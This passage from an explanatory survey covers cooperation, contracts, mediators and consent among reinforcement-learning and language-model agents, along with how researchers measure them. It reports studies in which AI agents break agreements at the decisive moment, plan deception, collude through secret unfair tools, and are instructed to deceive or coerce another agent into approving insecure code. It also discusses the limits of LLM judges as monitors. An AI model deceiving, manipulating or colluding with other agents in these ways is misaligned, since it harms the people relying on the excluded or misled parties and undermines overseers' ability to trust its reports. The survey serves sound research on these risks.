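A player that gets exactly what it demands accepts half the time. The number ε determines how sharply the player reacts to getting more or less than that. With ε = 0.05, the player accepts 88% of the time if it gets 0.1 points more than it demands, and 12% of the time if it gets 0.1 points less.

These players existed only as equations, which Nash and several assistants solved by computer to find equilibria. In a game where each pair could earn 0.2 points alone, the three players together obtained at least 0.9 of the available point once ε was 0.05 or lower. They also divided it quite evenly. The table compares Nash's equilibrium with the Shapley value and with the nucleolus, a division that minimizes the dissatisfaction of the worst-treated group. In the game shown, players 1 and 2 could earn 2/3 of a point without player 3, and no other pair could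 earn anything.

| | Players 1 and 2 (each) | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash's equilibrium** | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| **Nucleolus** | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| **Shapley value** | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Nash could not extend this solution to games where the strong pair earned more than about 0.7 points on its own, because the equations then produced negative probabilities. Player 3 no longer seemed to profit from accepting the leader of the other two. Nash suspected that in some games a coalition of two would win at the third player's expense.

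### Giving the same power to people

Nash believed that only experiments could settle how people play games. In *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012) had people play a three-person version of the model for a finite number of rounds. Some players were stronger, meaning they could earn more in a coalition with one other player. As in the model, a player could transfer their power to another, who then divided the coalition's payoff.

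The researchers found the method "quite successful in promoting efficiency", meaning that groups mostly formed the coalitions that paid well. A representative could gain immediately by keeping more than an equal share, but risked losing the others' cooperation later. In a single round, strong players often took roughly what the Shapley value or the nucleolus would give them. Over all rounds, however, the differences between players were rather small, and equal division was the best prediction for about 80% of groups. Those groups didn't necessarily split every payoff equally, because uneven rounds can add up to even totals if different players get to be the representative.

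The vote seems to have contributed a lot to this. Subjects tended to vote out representatives who kept too much, and they also reciprocated good or bad treatment in other ways. Nash and colleagues concluded that voting created a balance of power that did not depend on the players' strength.

Later experiments suggest that strength can be a disadvantage. In *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) replicated an older finding that other players often leave the bargainer with the most resources out of coalitions. The result held in a laboratory and on two online platforms. Strong bargainers claimed a larger share, which made them less attractive partners. Weak bargainers also expected such claims and turned to each other from the start, so a strong player could be excluded before making any demand. *Too Big to Prevail* reports that a player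 can also suffer from being "too strong" in coalitions whose members can renegotiate the division after joining. People who must consent before they know the terms seem to consider what the other player will be able to demand afterwards.

### Agents that learn to sign

When several reinforcement learning agents each learn from their own rewards in a social dilemma, they usually learn to defect.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied alliances with a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. When all players have used up their own chips, whoever holds the most chips wins 1 point, and tied winners share it. If everyone discards, each player gets 1/3 of a point. If two players give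 each other their chips, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. But each of the two would do better by receiving chips and giving none.

Three agents that learned independently soon discarded everything. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another agent's choices, the copied agent learned to give. Agents could thus learn to benefit from a partner that reciprocated, but they did not learn to reciprocate themselves.

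The researchers then added a signature rule. At each step, every agent could name a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents made identical offers, they had signed a contract, and the software allowed them to take only the promised actions. Two agents that could sign contracts consistently beat a third that could not, and each got a reward of 1/2. When all three could sign, they competed for contracts, and the rewards fluctuated as different pairs succeeded.

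The total payoff in Gifting is always 1 point, so contracts could not increase it. Each member of the pair gained 1/6 of a point and the excluded player lost 1/3. Hughes and colleagues describe the exchange of chips as a toy model of economic activity, but in terms of payoffs it is collusion, since two players agreed to a contract that reduced the payoff of a third, who had no say in it.

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) used contracts that could raise the agents' total reward. The contracts move reward between agents depending on what happens in the game. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, they can still take any action, but the transfers change which actions are worth taking.

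One of their five test games is Cleanup, in which agents collect apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river brings no reward, so each agent prefers to collect apples while others clean. A contract could give an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removed, taken equally from the other agents. In another game, slow cars block an ambulance that loses 100 points for every moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance can give the cars points to let it pass.

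Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if the available contracts are varied enough and all agents can observe the whole game, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff. This result is stronger than that of Tewolde and colleagues, who prove only that a good equilibrium exists. The stronger result holds because a single agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the other player gets 1 point without a contract, and the two can earn 4 together. The proposer can offer a contract that makes both players cooperate and transfers 1 point from the other player to the proposer. The proposer then gets 3 points and the other player still gets 1.

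The proposer thus takes the whole gain, and the other agents get no more than they would have had anyway, despite their right to veto. The result can also fail if more than one agent is allowed to propose. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of payments to make outcomes fairer, though this may reduce the total gain.

In one set of experiments, groups of two, four and eight trained agents reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with contracts. Agents without contracts did far worse, even if they could give each other reward. Ordinary training was not enough in harder games such as Cleanup with four or eight agents, because agents play badly under any contract early in training, so the proposer cannot tell which contracts are good.

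The researchers solved this by splitting the training in two. The agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which ones to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, the total payoff then nearly always matched or exceeded that of a single program trained to control all the agents. The exception was an apple-harvesting game with only two agents. They had so much space that they hardly competed, and they did best without contracts.

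### Why learning to consent is difficult

The agents in Gifting had trouble learning to sign contracts when the researchers replaced perfect enforcement with penalties. An agent had six steps to carry out a promised action and lost 1 point if it failed. An untrained agent acts almost at random and often breaks its contracts, so it learns that signing leads to penalties and stops signing before it plays well enough to keep a promise.

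Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by pushing agents to offer contracts during training. The software picked a random contract for two agents and made each offer it with a probability of at least 50%. The agents first learned to sign contracts not to give each other chips, and later found the more profitable contracts to exchange them. They continued to sign contracts when the researchers tested them without the forced offers, although they gave fewer chips than under perfect enforcement.

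Christoffersen and colleagues also relaxed the consent requirement during training. While the agents were learning which contracts to accept, the software counted the decisions of only two of the agents responding to each proposal. In a group of eight, this meant ignoring five of the seven possible vetoes. It is much harder to find, by trial and error, a contract that everyone accepts than one that two agents accept. These experiments show that agents can learn to use contracts with some help, but not that they would start signing them without it.

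### Agents that learn to delegate

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator at the same time as the agents it could act for. Earlier theory had assumed a mediator with a fixed plan, but this mediator had to learn one, and the agents had to learn from experience whether to trust it. An agent let the mediator act for it by choosing an extra action called "commit".

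In the prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator almost always defected. When a mediator was available, they delegated to it about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate 98% of the time if both agents delegated and about 1% of the time if only one did. This is almost exactly the plan that theory recommends, although the researchers had trained the mediator only to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegated to it.

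That goal was not enough in larger groups. Suppose each of three players can keep 1 point or contribute it to a common pot, which is then doubled and shared equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1 point. If only two contribute, each gains 1/3 of a point, while the player who keeps their point gains 4/3. A mediator that maximizes the combined payoff of two delegating players contributes for both, so the third player does better by not delegating.

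Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained another mediator with two further conditions. On average, an agent who delegates should do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent who stays out should do no better than it would by delegating. In the three-player game, when two players delegate, the mediator can meet these conditions by contributing for them only 75% of the time. The player who stays out then gets an average of 75% of 4/3 points, or 1 point, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator came close, contributing about 77% of the time.

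The table shows average rewards on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody does.

| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator without the conditions | Mediator with the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With ten or more agents, the mediator without the conditions achieved almost nothing because few agents delegated to it. The mediator with the conditions kept most agents delegating, but did so by sometimes not cooperating on their behalf. When two of three players delegate, this lowers each delegating player's expected gain from 1/3 to 1/4 of a point.

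Rewards were also higher when agents committed for longer. In a version of the game with many steps and three agents, the mediator with the conditions reached a reward of 0.478 when agents could withdraw at every step, and 0.986 when they had to delegate for ten steps at a time. The mediator without the conditions went from 0.145 to 0.963. With longer commitments, delegating has to benefit an agent only on average over the whole period. This gives the mediator more freedom, but an agent that would do better by withdrawing cannot leave until the period ends.

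Researchers have since re-examined who benefits from a mediator, for example in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### What agents gain by breaking agreements

Agents could not break their word under either the mediators or the payment contracts, because the software carried out whatever they had agreed to. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) compared binding with non-binding agreements in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete to control a majority of the supply centres on a map of Europe. Players move their armies and fleets simultaneously and often need each other's support.

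The researchers took programs that had learned to play Diplomacy without communicating, and gave them two ways to make agreements about the next turn. The first let two players agree to a peace, which ruled out moves into each other's territory. The second let each player propose a plan to every other player, specifying all the moves of both sides. Each player then chose one plan, and two players had an agreement if they chose the same one. To judge a deal, the programs simulated how the next turn might go with and without it, and looked for deals that benefited both sides.

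When agreements were binding, programs that could make peace won up to 56% more often than programs that could not communicate, and programs that could agree on detailed plans won up to 2.49 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of players who could negotiate.

The researchers then allowed programs to sign an agreement and ignore it. The more sophisticated of these deviators assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the best move against the partner's limited options. It won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their agreements. The agreement helped the deviator because the deviator could use it to predict what its partner would do.

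Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Some programs stopped making agreements with any player that had broken one, which reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Others punished the deviator for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised the difference between their own estimated chance of winning and the deviator's, instead of only their own chance. When most players did this, deviators won less often than the players who kept their agreements.

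A cleverer deviator could still gain a little. The researchers built one that kept its agreements until breaking one would bring a large enough immediate gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds against six opponents that punished broken agreements. The best version won 1.7% more often than its opponents when players could make peace agreements, and 1.0% more often when they could agree on detailed plans. If each player wins about one game in seven, a 1.7% advantage is roughly one extra win in 400 games.

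This deviator kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and 99.7% of its detailed plans. When it broke a peace agreement, it did so in turn 82 on average, in games that lasted an average of 101 turns. It won 53.1% of those games, but part of the reason must be that it waited until it was already in a strong position. Still, a player can keep almost all of its promises and break the one that matters most. A repeated prisoner's dilemma offers less scope for this because the stakes are the same in every round.

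Unlike a player using grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, a Diplomacy player who punishes a deviator gives up some of its own chance of winning, so it could gain by leaving the punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishing players was close to an equilibrium but not quite in one. They suggest that playing several games against the same opponents, or tracking reputations, might make cooperation more stable.

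### Agents built for one game

We can't tell from these studies which consent rule works best, because designers built each trained agent for one rule, and the games and measures of success differed. Tewolde and colleagues later compared the rules and, in the same study, ran the first test of mediators with language models. Their agents wrote the proposals themselves, whereas Christoffersen and colleagues had to design a suitable type of contract for each game by hand.

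The trained agents could also tell each other very little. A contract in Gifting consisted of a partner and two moves, and a contract in Cleanup was a single number, the payment for removing waste. The Diplomacy programs exchanged lists of permitted moves. The terms were always exact, and both sides read them the same way. A Diplomacy program could mislead its partner by signing a plan and not following it, but unlike an asker in the signing game, it could not misdescribe the plan, invent a reason for it or pressure a hesitant partner.

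Kramár and colleagues mention the lack of natural language as a limitation of their work. Cicero, a Diplomacy program from a research team at Meta, combined strategic planning with negotiation in ordinary written language. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, it played at a human level. However, it was built only to play Diplomacy.

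## How are cooperation and manipulation measured?

Agents that talk to each other can both cooperate with and mislead each other in the same game, so researchers need several measures to describe what happened. In the made-up log below, agents A and B play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before each round, A writes a private plan and then announces a move. B announces nothing and always plays the move A announced.

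| Number of rounds | A's private plan | A's announcement | A's move | B's move | Payoffs per round (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| 2 | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| 3 | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 3, 0 |
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 3, 0 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |

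### Cooperation and welfare

The cooperation rate is the share of all moves that are cooperative. A cooperates in four of the ten rounds and B in eight, so the rate is 12 out of 20 moves, or 60%.

To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues rescale the results so that universal defection scores 0 and full cooperation scores 1:

score = (mean payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect)

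A earns 22 points and B earns 10, a mean of 1.6 per player per round. The score is therefore (1.6 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.6. The score matches the cooperation rate because each cooperative move in this game adds 1 point to the pair's total.

In other games, the welfare score and the cooperation rate can differ. In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues used, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the investor cooperates and the other player keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the other player gets 20. The mean is still 10, so the welfare score is a perfect 1, although the cooperation rate is only 50% and the investor would have done better if both had defected.

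The cooperation rate is also hard to define when players have more than two actions. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each choose a number from 2 to 5, and their combined payoff is highest when both choose 5. If both settle on 4, they get 4 points each, for a welfare score of (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.67. But their cooperation rate is 0 if only 5 counts as cooperating.

Group averages do not show who benefits. In the log, A's mean payoff is 2.2 and B's is 1.0, so their individual scores are 1.2 and 0. A took the whole gain from cooperation, and B did no better than it would have under universal defection.

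A player can also score above 1 because of contract payments rather than exploitation. Suppose both players cooperate in every round under a contract that makes B pay A half a point each time. A then earns 2.5 points per round and B earns 1.5, for scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The payment cancels out in the average, so the pair still scores 1. Two of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested scored above 1 under contracts.

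When a game may end after any round, early payoffs should also count for more than later ones. With a continuation probability of 0.8, an agent that earns 3 points in the first round and 0 in the second has a weighted average of 3/(1 + 0.8) = 1.67. In the reverse order, the average is (0.8 × 3)/(1 + 0.8) = 1.33. Tewolde and colleagues warn against unweighted averages because they measure performance in a different game from the one described in the agents' instructions.

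### Success in a changing population

An agent's average payoff depends on its opponents. A model might do well only by exploiting weak models that people would soon stop using. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also simulate users who switch to more successful models, with a method called replicator dynamics. Every model starts with an equal share of the population, and the shares then change according to the rule

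new share of model k = x_k exp(0.1 f_k) / Σ_j x_j exp(0.1 f_j),

where x_k is the model's current share and f_k its average payoff against the current population. The sum covers all models, so that the new shares add up to 1.

Suppose half of the agents sign a good contract whenever they can and the other half always refuse. Two signers get 2 points each, and any other pair gets 1 point each. Signers average 1.5 points and refusers 1, so the signers' share after one step is

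0.5e^0.15 / (0.5e^0.15 + 0.5e^0.10) = 0.512.

Without contracts, cooperators in a population split equally between cooperators and defectors average 1 point, while defectors average 2. The cooperators' share therefore falls from 50% to 47.5% in one step.

Tewolde and colleagues run the simulation for 1,000 steps and report each model's fitness, which is its payoff against the final population. In the example with contracts, signers take over almost the whole population and end with a fitness of 2, while a refuser would still get 1. Fitness shows which behaviour earns high payoffs in the long run, but the simulation assumes that users care only about payoffs. The result also depends on which models the researchers included at the start.

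Deviation ratings, another method in *CoopEval*, treat the choice of a model as a game between users. The method looks for probability distributions over combinations of models under which no user would gain by committing to one model in advance. It chooses the distribution that makes committing least attractive, and gives the best ranks to the models that users would lose least by committing to. Adding a copy of a model does not change the ratings, which is useful when several models behave alike. But the ranks do not measure the level of cooperation, since six models have an average rank of 3.5 whether they all cooperate or all defect.

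### Broken promises

A's announcements are not binding, and A breaks several of them. To study such behaviour, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had each agent write a private plan, make a public announcement and then choose an action. They compare the three steps as follows:

- **Promise deception:** the announcement differs from the private plan.
- **Commitment breaking:** the action differs from the announcement.
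- **Premeditation rate:** the share of broken announcements that also involved promise deception.

In symbols, the premeditation rate is

PR = N(action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / N(action ≠ announcement),

where N is the number of cases across all agents and rounds.

In the log, A's announcement differs from its private plan in five of the ten rounds, so its promise deception rate is 50%. A breaks four of its ten announcements, so its commitment-breaking rate is 40%. Three of those four broken announcements also differ from its private plan, so its premeditation rate is 75%.

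In the remaining case, A planned to cooperate, announced it and then defected. Shi and colleagues call this an impulsive deviation, but an agent could have had a good reason to change its mind, because agents in their experiment saw everyone's announcements before acting. In two other rounds, A planned to deceive B but then kept its word, and in two more it announced that it would defect and did so. A was completely honest in those last two rounds, although neither player cooperated.

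Shi and colleagues' formula can conflict with their written definition of premeditation when there are more than two actions. Suppose an agent can contribute between 0 and 5 tokens to a common pot. It plans to contribute 2, announces 5 and contributes 0. Under the formula, this deviation is premeditated because the announcement differs from both the plan and the action. Under the written definition, it is not premeditated because the action matches neither the plan nor the announcement. If one of A's three premeditated deviations had been like this, the premeditation rate would be 75% under the formula and 50% under the written definition. With only two actions, a plan and an action that both differ from the announcement must be the same, so the definitions agree.

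The premeditation rate can also be based on very few broken promises. An agent that breaks only one of its thousand promises has a rate of either 0% or 100%, and the rate is undefined for an agent that breaks none.

None of these measures accounts for how large a deviation is or whom it harms. Contributing 4 tokens after announcing 5 counts the same as contributing none. A broken promise can also help others. In one game from Shi and colleagues, diners split a bill equally, and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. One group of models regularly announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off than if the models had kept their word.

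### Signs of manipulation

The payoff gap is the difference between the mean payoffs of two types of agent. In the log it is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2 points per round in A's favour. Shi and colleagues use it to see whether one model exploits another in a mixed group. A gap alone does not prove manipulation, because B might be generous or bad at the game. Comparing it with the gap when A cannot make announcements would show how much the announcements contribute. A gap of zero does not prove honesty either, since two agents may deceive each other equally often.

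A more direct test compares how often an agent approves requests with and without an attempt to influence it. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in several settings where one agent asks another to approve something it should reject, such as insecure code. They told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the other in some runs, but not in the baseline runs.

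Suppose a signer approves 10 of 100 harmful requests in the baseline, and 40 of 100 when the asker has instructions to deceive it. The instructions raise the approval rate by 30 percentage points. But some askers may not follow them. If 60 of the 100 askers try to deceive the signer and 33 of them get approval, the approval rate after an attempt is 55%, which is 45 points above the baseline.

Smith and colleagues report both kinds of figure. The 30-point difference is better evidence of cause and effect, because the experimenters decide which askers receive the instructions. With the other figure, the askers decide whether to attempt deception, and they might do so mainly when the signer seems easy to fool, which would make deception look more effective than it is.

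Both figures can still be too high if the runs differ in length. In Smith and colleagues' approval settings, a baseline run ended with the first decision, but a run with influence could continue after a refusal, for up to four messages from each agent. Suppose a signer has a 10% chance of approving a harmful request each time it decides, regardless of what the asker writes. The chance of at least one approval in four independent decisions is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Repeated asking alone would then raise the measured approval rate by 24 percentage points.

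Another approach is to combine cooperation and manipulation in one score. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulated a network of 80 simple agents that a language model tried to influence. Its score multiplies the cooperation rate by measures of autonomy, integrity and fairness, each between 0 and 1. When the language model could use any tactic, the cooperation rate was 0.873 but the combined score was 0.645. Under the full set of restrictions, cooperation fell to 0.770 and the combined score rose to 0.741.

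A score that combines cooperation with other qualities, such as autonomy, makes it harder to present manipulated cooperation as a success, but it depends on how researchers measure those qualities. De Curtò and de Zarzà calculated autonomy as 1 − 0.18q instead of observing it, where q is the agents' average exposure to influence, weighted by their susceptibility. Changing the 0.18 would change the score even if every agent behaved exactly as before.

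### Signs of collusion

In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments with secret and unfair tools, the adoption rate is the share of offers that an agent accepts. A tool switches on only if the agent's chosen partner also consents, so they separately report an activation rate, the share of offers that end with the tool switched on. If an agent accepts 90 of 100 offers and its chosen partners agree in 27 cases, the adoption rate is 90% and the activation rate is 27%. An agent that is willing to collude but keeps choosing a partner who refuses will have a high adoption rate and a low activation rate.

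A refusal is also hard to interpret by itself, because the model might refuse any tool. Zeng and Rudzicz therefore offered the same models useful tools that were available to every player on equal terms. Of the two models that refused all the unfair tools, one accepted all the fair ones and the other refused those too, so only the first model's answers show that it distinguished between the offers. An agent that accepts an unfair tool might likewise accept any tool, and the adoption rate does not measure how the agent would use it.

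*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion in agents' actions. It studies teams that are supposed to work towards a common goal, such as dividing up software tasks. Its overall regret metric is the share of the best possible total that the team fails to achieve. In the log, full cooperation would have earned 40 points and the agents earned 32, so the regret is (40 − 32)/40 = 20%. The welfare score of 0.6 for the same log implies a larger shortfall, 40%, because it measures only the gain over universal defection.

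Overall regret does not show who caused the loss or who benefited. For this, Nakamura and colleagues calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. They then define

coalition advantage = mean regret of outsiders − mean regret of coalition members.

B cooperated in eight of the ten rounds and would have gained 1 point in each by defecting, so its mean regret is 0.8. A cooperated in four, so its mean regret is 0.4. If A were the coalition and B the outsider, the coalition advantage would be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This example only illustrates the calculation, because an actual coalition has at least two members.

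This example also shows why the measure is less suitable for social dilemmas, where cooperation itself creates regret. Even in a team with a common goal, the measure can miss harm. If two colluders take all the good tasks and nobody gains from duplicating them, an outsider with a bad task has nothing better to switch to. Its regret is zero, although the collusion has left it worse off. Regret can also come from poor coordination, so researchers need to compare the result with similar runs in which the agents could not collude.

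### Measuring consent

An agreement can fail at several stages. Suppose 50 pairs of agents have the chance to make a contract. Forty pairs propose one, 30 proposals win a vote, both agents sign in 24 cases, and both keep the terms in 18. The acceptance rate is 80% among contracts that reached the signing stage, but only 48% among all pairs. Agents keep 75% of the signed contracts, but only 36% of all pairs sign a contract and keep it. The share of contracts kept is informative only if agents can break them.

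Signing a contract does not necessarily give agents a reason to cooperate. The earlier contract for the prisoner's dilemma makes cooperating the better choice only if a lone defector loses more than 1 point under it. A lone defector that loses only 0.5 points still gets 2.5, more than the 2 it would get by cooperating, so every pair could sign this contract and then defect.

Tewolde and colleagues test whether each proposal makes cooperation a Nash equilibrium and whether it makes cooperation weakly dominant. Weak dominance is safer for an agent that does not know what its partner will do. For mediators, they apply the same tests to delegating, provided that the mediator cooperates when everyone delegates. A proposal can pass these tests and still be unfair. A failure does not always reflect badly on the agent that wrote the proposal, because in two of their four games no mediator can make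 delegating weakly dominant.

A high acceptance rate may mean that the terms are good, that the agents trust each other or that they will sign anything. Suppose a signer in the signing game receives 80 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones, and loses 1 point for each harmless request it signs and 6 for each harmful one. A careful signer approves all the harmless requests and refuses all the harmful ones. A careless signer approves 80% of each kind. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, but the careful signer loses 80 points and the careless one loses 160.

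Reporting approval rates separately for harmless and harmful requests would reveal this difference. However, approving harmful requests can be rational for an agent that cannot tell them from harmless ones, so it is not always a sign of gullibility. To find out why an agent signs, researchers can vary one thing at a time. An agent that signs because the terms are good should sign less often when they get worse. An agent that trusts its partner for good reason should become more cautious after the partner deceives it. A gullible agent might change its answer when the asker adds a reassuring message to the same request.

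### Language models as judges

Researchers often use another language model to read the agents' messages or reasoning, because there are too many for people to check. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 identify which of 15 justifications appeared in the reasoning for each decision, such as maximising one's own payoff or rewarding a partner's cooperation. Smith and colleagues used language models to detect false claims, defined as statements that the documents in the scenario contradict. This definition makes false claims easier to detect, but it excludes statements that are true but misleading, such as a request that mentions only the benefits.

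In the first version of their study, Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the agents' messages for collusion and averaged its scores over three different prompts. The judge missed some apparent collusion that showed up in the coalition advantage, and it flagged agents that discussed collusion but did not gain from it. Some models wrote much more than others, and the researchers could not tell which features of the messages had influenced the judge. Averaging makes the score less sensitive to the prompts' wording, but it cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes with every prompt. Both GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were among the players in the studies they judged, so some players' reasoning may have been more familiar to them than others'.

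Even an accurate judge can give a misleading total when manipulation is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations contain collusion, and a judge detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 45 conversations correctly and 95 incorrectly. The reported rate is then 14% instead of the true 5%, and about two thirds of the flagged conversations contain no collusion. People can estimate both error rates by checking a random sample that includes conversations the judge did not flag.

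### What a private plan can prove

An agent's private plan seems to be better evidence of intent than a judge's opinion, because it can predict what the agent does. For example, an agent may write that it will announce cooperation and then defect, and do exactly that. But the plan is also text that the model produced in response to a prompt, so Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation and caution that the plans may not reflect the process that led to the action.

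Their prompts may influence the results. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will announce, which may suggest that the two could differ. Before the final choice, another prompt shows the agent its plan and announcement again. The agent may then defect partly because it is continuing a text that already includes its plan to defect.

Researchers could test this by leaving the plan out of the final prompt or replacing it with another. If agents often followed plans they had not written, a match between plan and action would be weaker evidence that they had intended the deception from the start. The absence of a deceptive plan also proves little, since a model can mislead its partner without first writing down that it means to.

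## How do language-model agents play when nothing binds them?

To judge whether a consent rule helps, researchers need to know what agents do without one. In an ordinary repeated game, an agent can still reward or punish its partner in later rounds and make announcements that nobody enforces. Language models differ greatly in how they use these options, and studies of the same model sometimes have opposite results.

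### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

In an early test, Akata and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and badly in games where players must coordinate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. It did the same when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, or described the payoffs as dollars instead of points.

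Two other versions of the prompt help explain this. When told in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. When told that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in the third round. It could resume cooperating after a defection, but did so only when the prompt gave it a reason to treat the defection as an accident.

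### Cooperation when the game may soon end

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models cooperate less when they are less likely to meet their partner again. They ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the cooperator got 0.

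Most of the tournaments began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten classic programs, such as tit-for-tat, and two language models. Every player played every other player. Strategies that scored above average then gained copies, which replaced copies of the other strategies, and the new population played again, for five phases in all. In their prompt, the models were instructed to maximise their total score and were given the probability that the match would end after any given round.

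With these payoffs, grim trigger can support cooperation if δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. This condition holds when the chance of ending is 10% or 25% (δ = 0.9 or 0.75), but not when it is 75% (δ = 0.25). The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

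Gemini's behaviour fits the theory, unlike GPT-4o mini's. In the tournament with the 75% chance, Gemini grew from 2 players to 16. A version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection filled the other 8 places, and GPT-4o mini disappeared after two phases. GPT-4o mini's 96% rate therefore mostly describes opening moves, because it comes from only two phases of matches that lasted 1.3 rounds on average. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, and small early differences can grow as successful strategies multiply.

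In another tournament, three language models from different companies played each other, a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy, and a program that moved at random. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that even Gemini recognised that cooperation is worthwhile among capable opponents. A simpler explanation is that this population contained fewer programs that defect without provocation, which gave the models less to retaliate against.

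### Reading a strategy from single decisions

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A tournament, by contrast, shows only how a model played against the opponents it met. The researchers asked each question 50 times, used the same payoffs as Payne and Alloui-Cros, and called the two options L and R. The table shows how often four of the models chose to cooperate.

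| Previous round | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Only the model defected | 100% | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Both defected | 100% | 42% | 0% | 56% |

The fifth model, GPT-5, played much like Claude, except that it cooperated only 54% of the time after exploiting its partner. All five models would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner, so matches between different pairs could look the same. The models differed after a defection, when GPT-4o defected for good, as in grim trigger, while Claude defected once and then tried to restore cooperation.

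Claude's strategy has a weakness. Against a partner that always defects, Claude cooperates in one round, defects in the next, and then cooperates again because both players have just defected. The partner earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3 points, which is exactly what it would earn by cooperating. But the 5 comes first, so always defecting is better if there is any chance that the game will end:

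(5 + δ)/(1 − δ²) > 3/(1 − δ) for every δ < 1.

At δ = 0.8, the partner can expect 16.1 points from defecting and 15 from cooperating. Claude averages only half a point per round against such a partner.

Pal and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt that gave the probability of the game ending after each round, from 1% to 50%. Claude did not change its strategy. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the end became more likely, which is broadly what theory recommends, but neither model's strategy was a Nash equilibrium at any of these probabilities. Llama used grim trigger throughout, which is an equilibrium with these payoffs up to an ending probability of 50%. Llama had been more forgiving when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", so it responded to the added sentence but not to the specific probability.

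The models also played each other in games they knew would last exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. The other four cooperated to the end, although each could have gained 2 points by defecting in the final round, with no risk of punishment.

Such restraint depends on the instructions. The original prompt explained that points would add up but did not set a goal. When the researchers added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Cooperation rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, because only some prompts include such a goal. The goal doesn't always have the same effect, though. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar instruction and still cooperated 85% of the time when matches were likely to be long.

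### Differences between developers and generations

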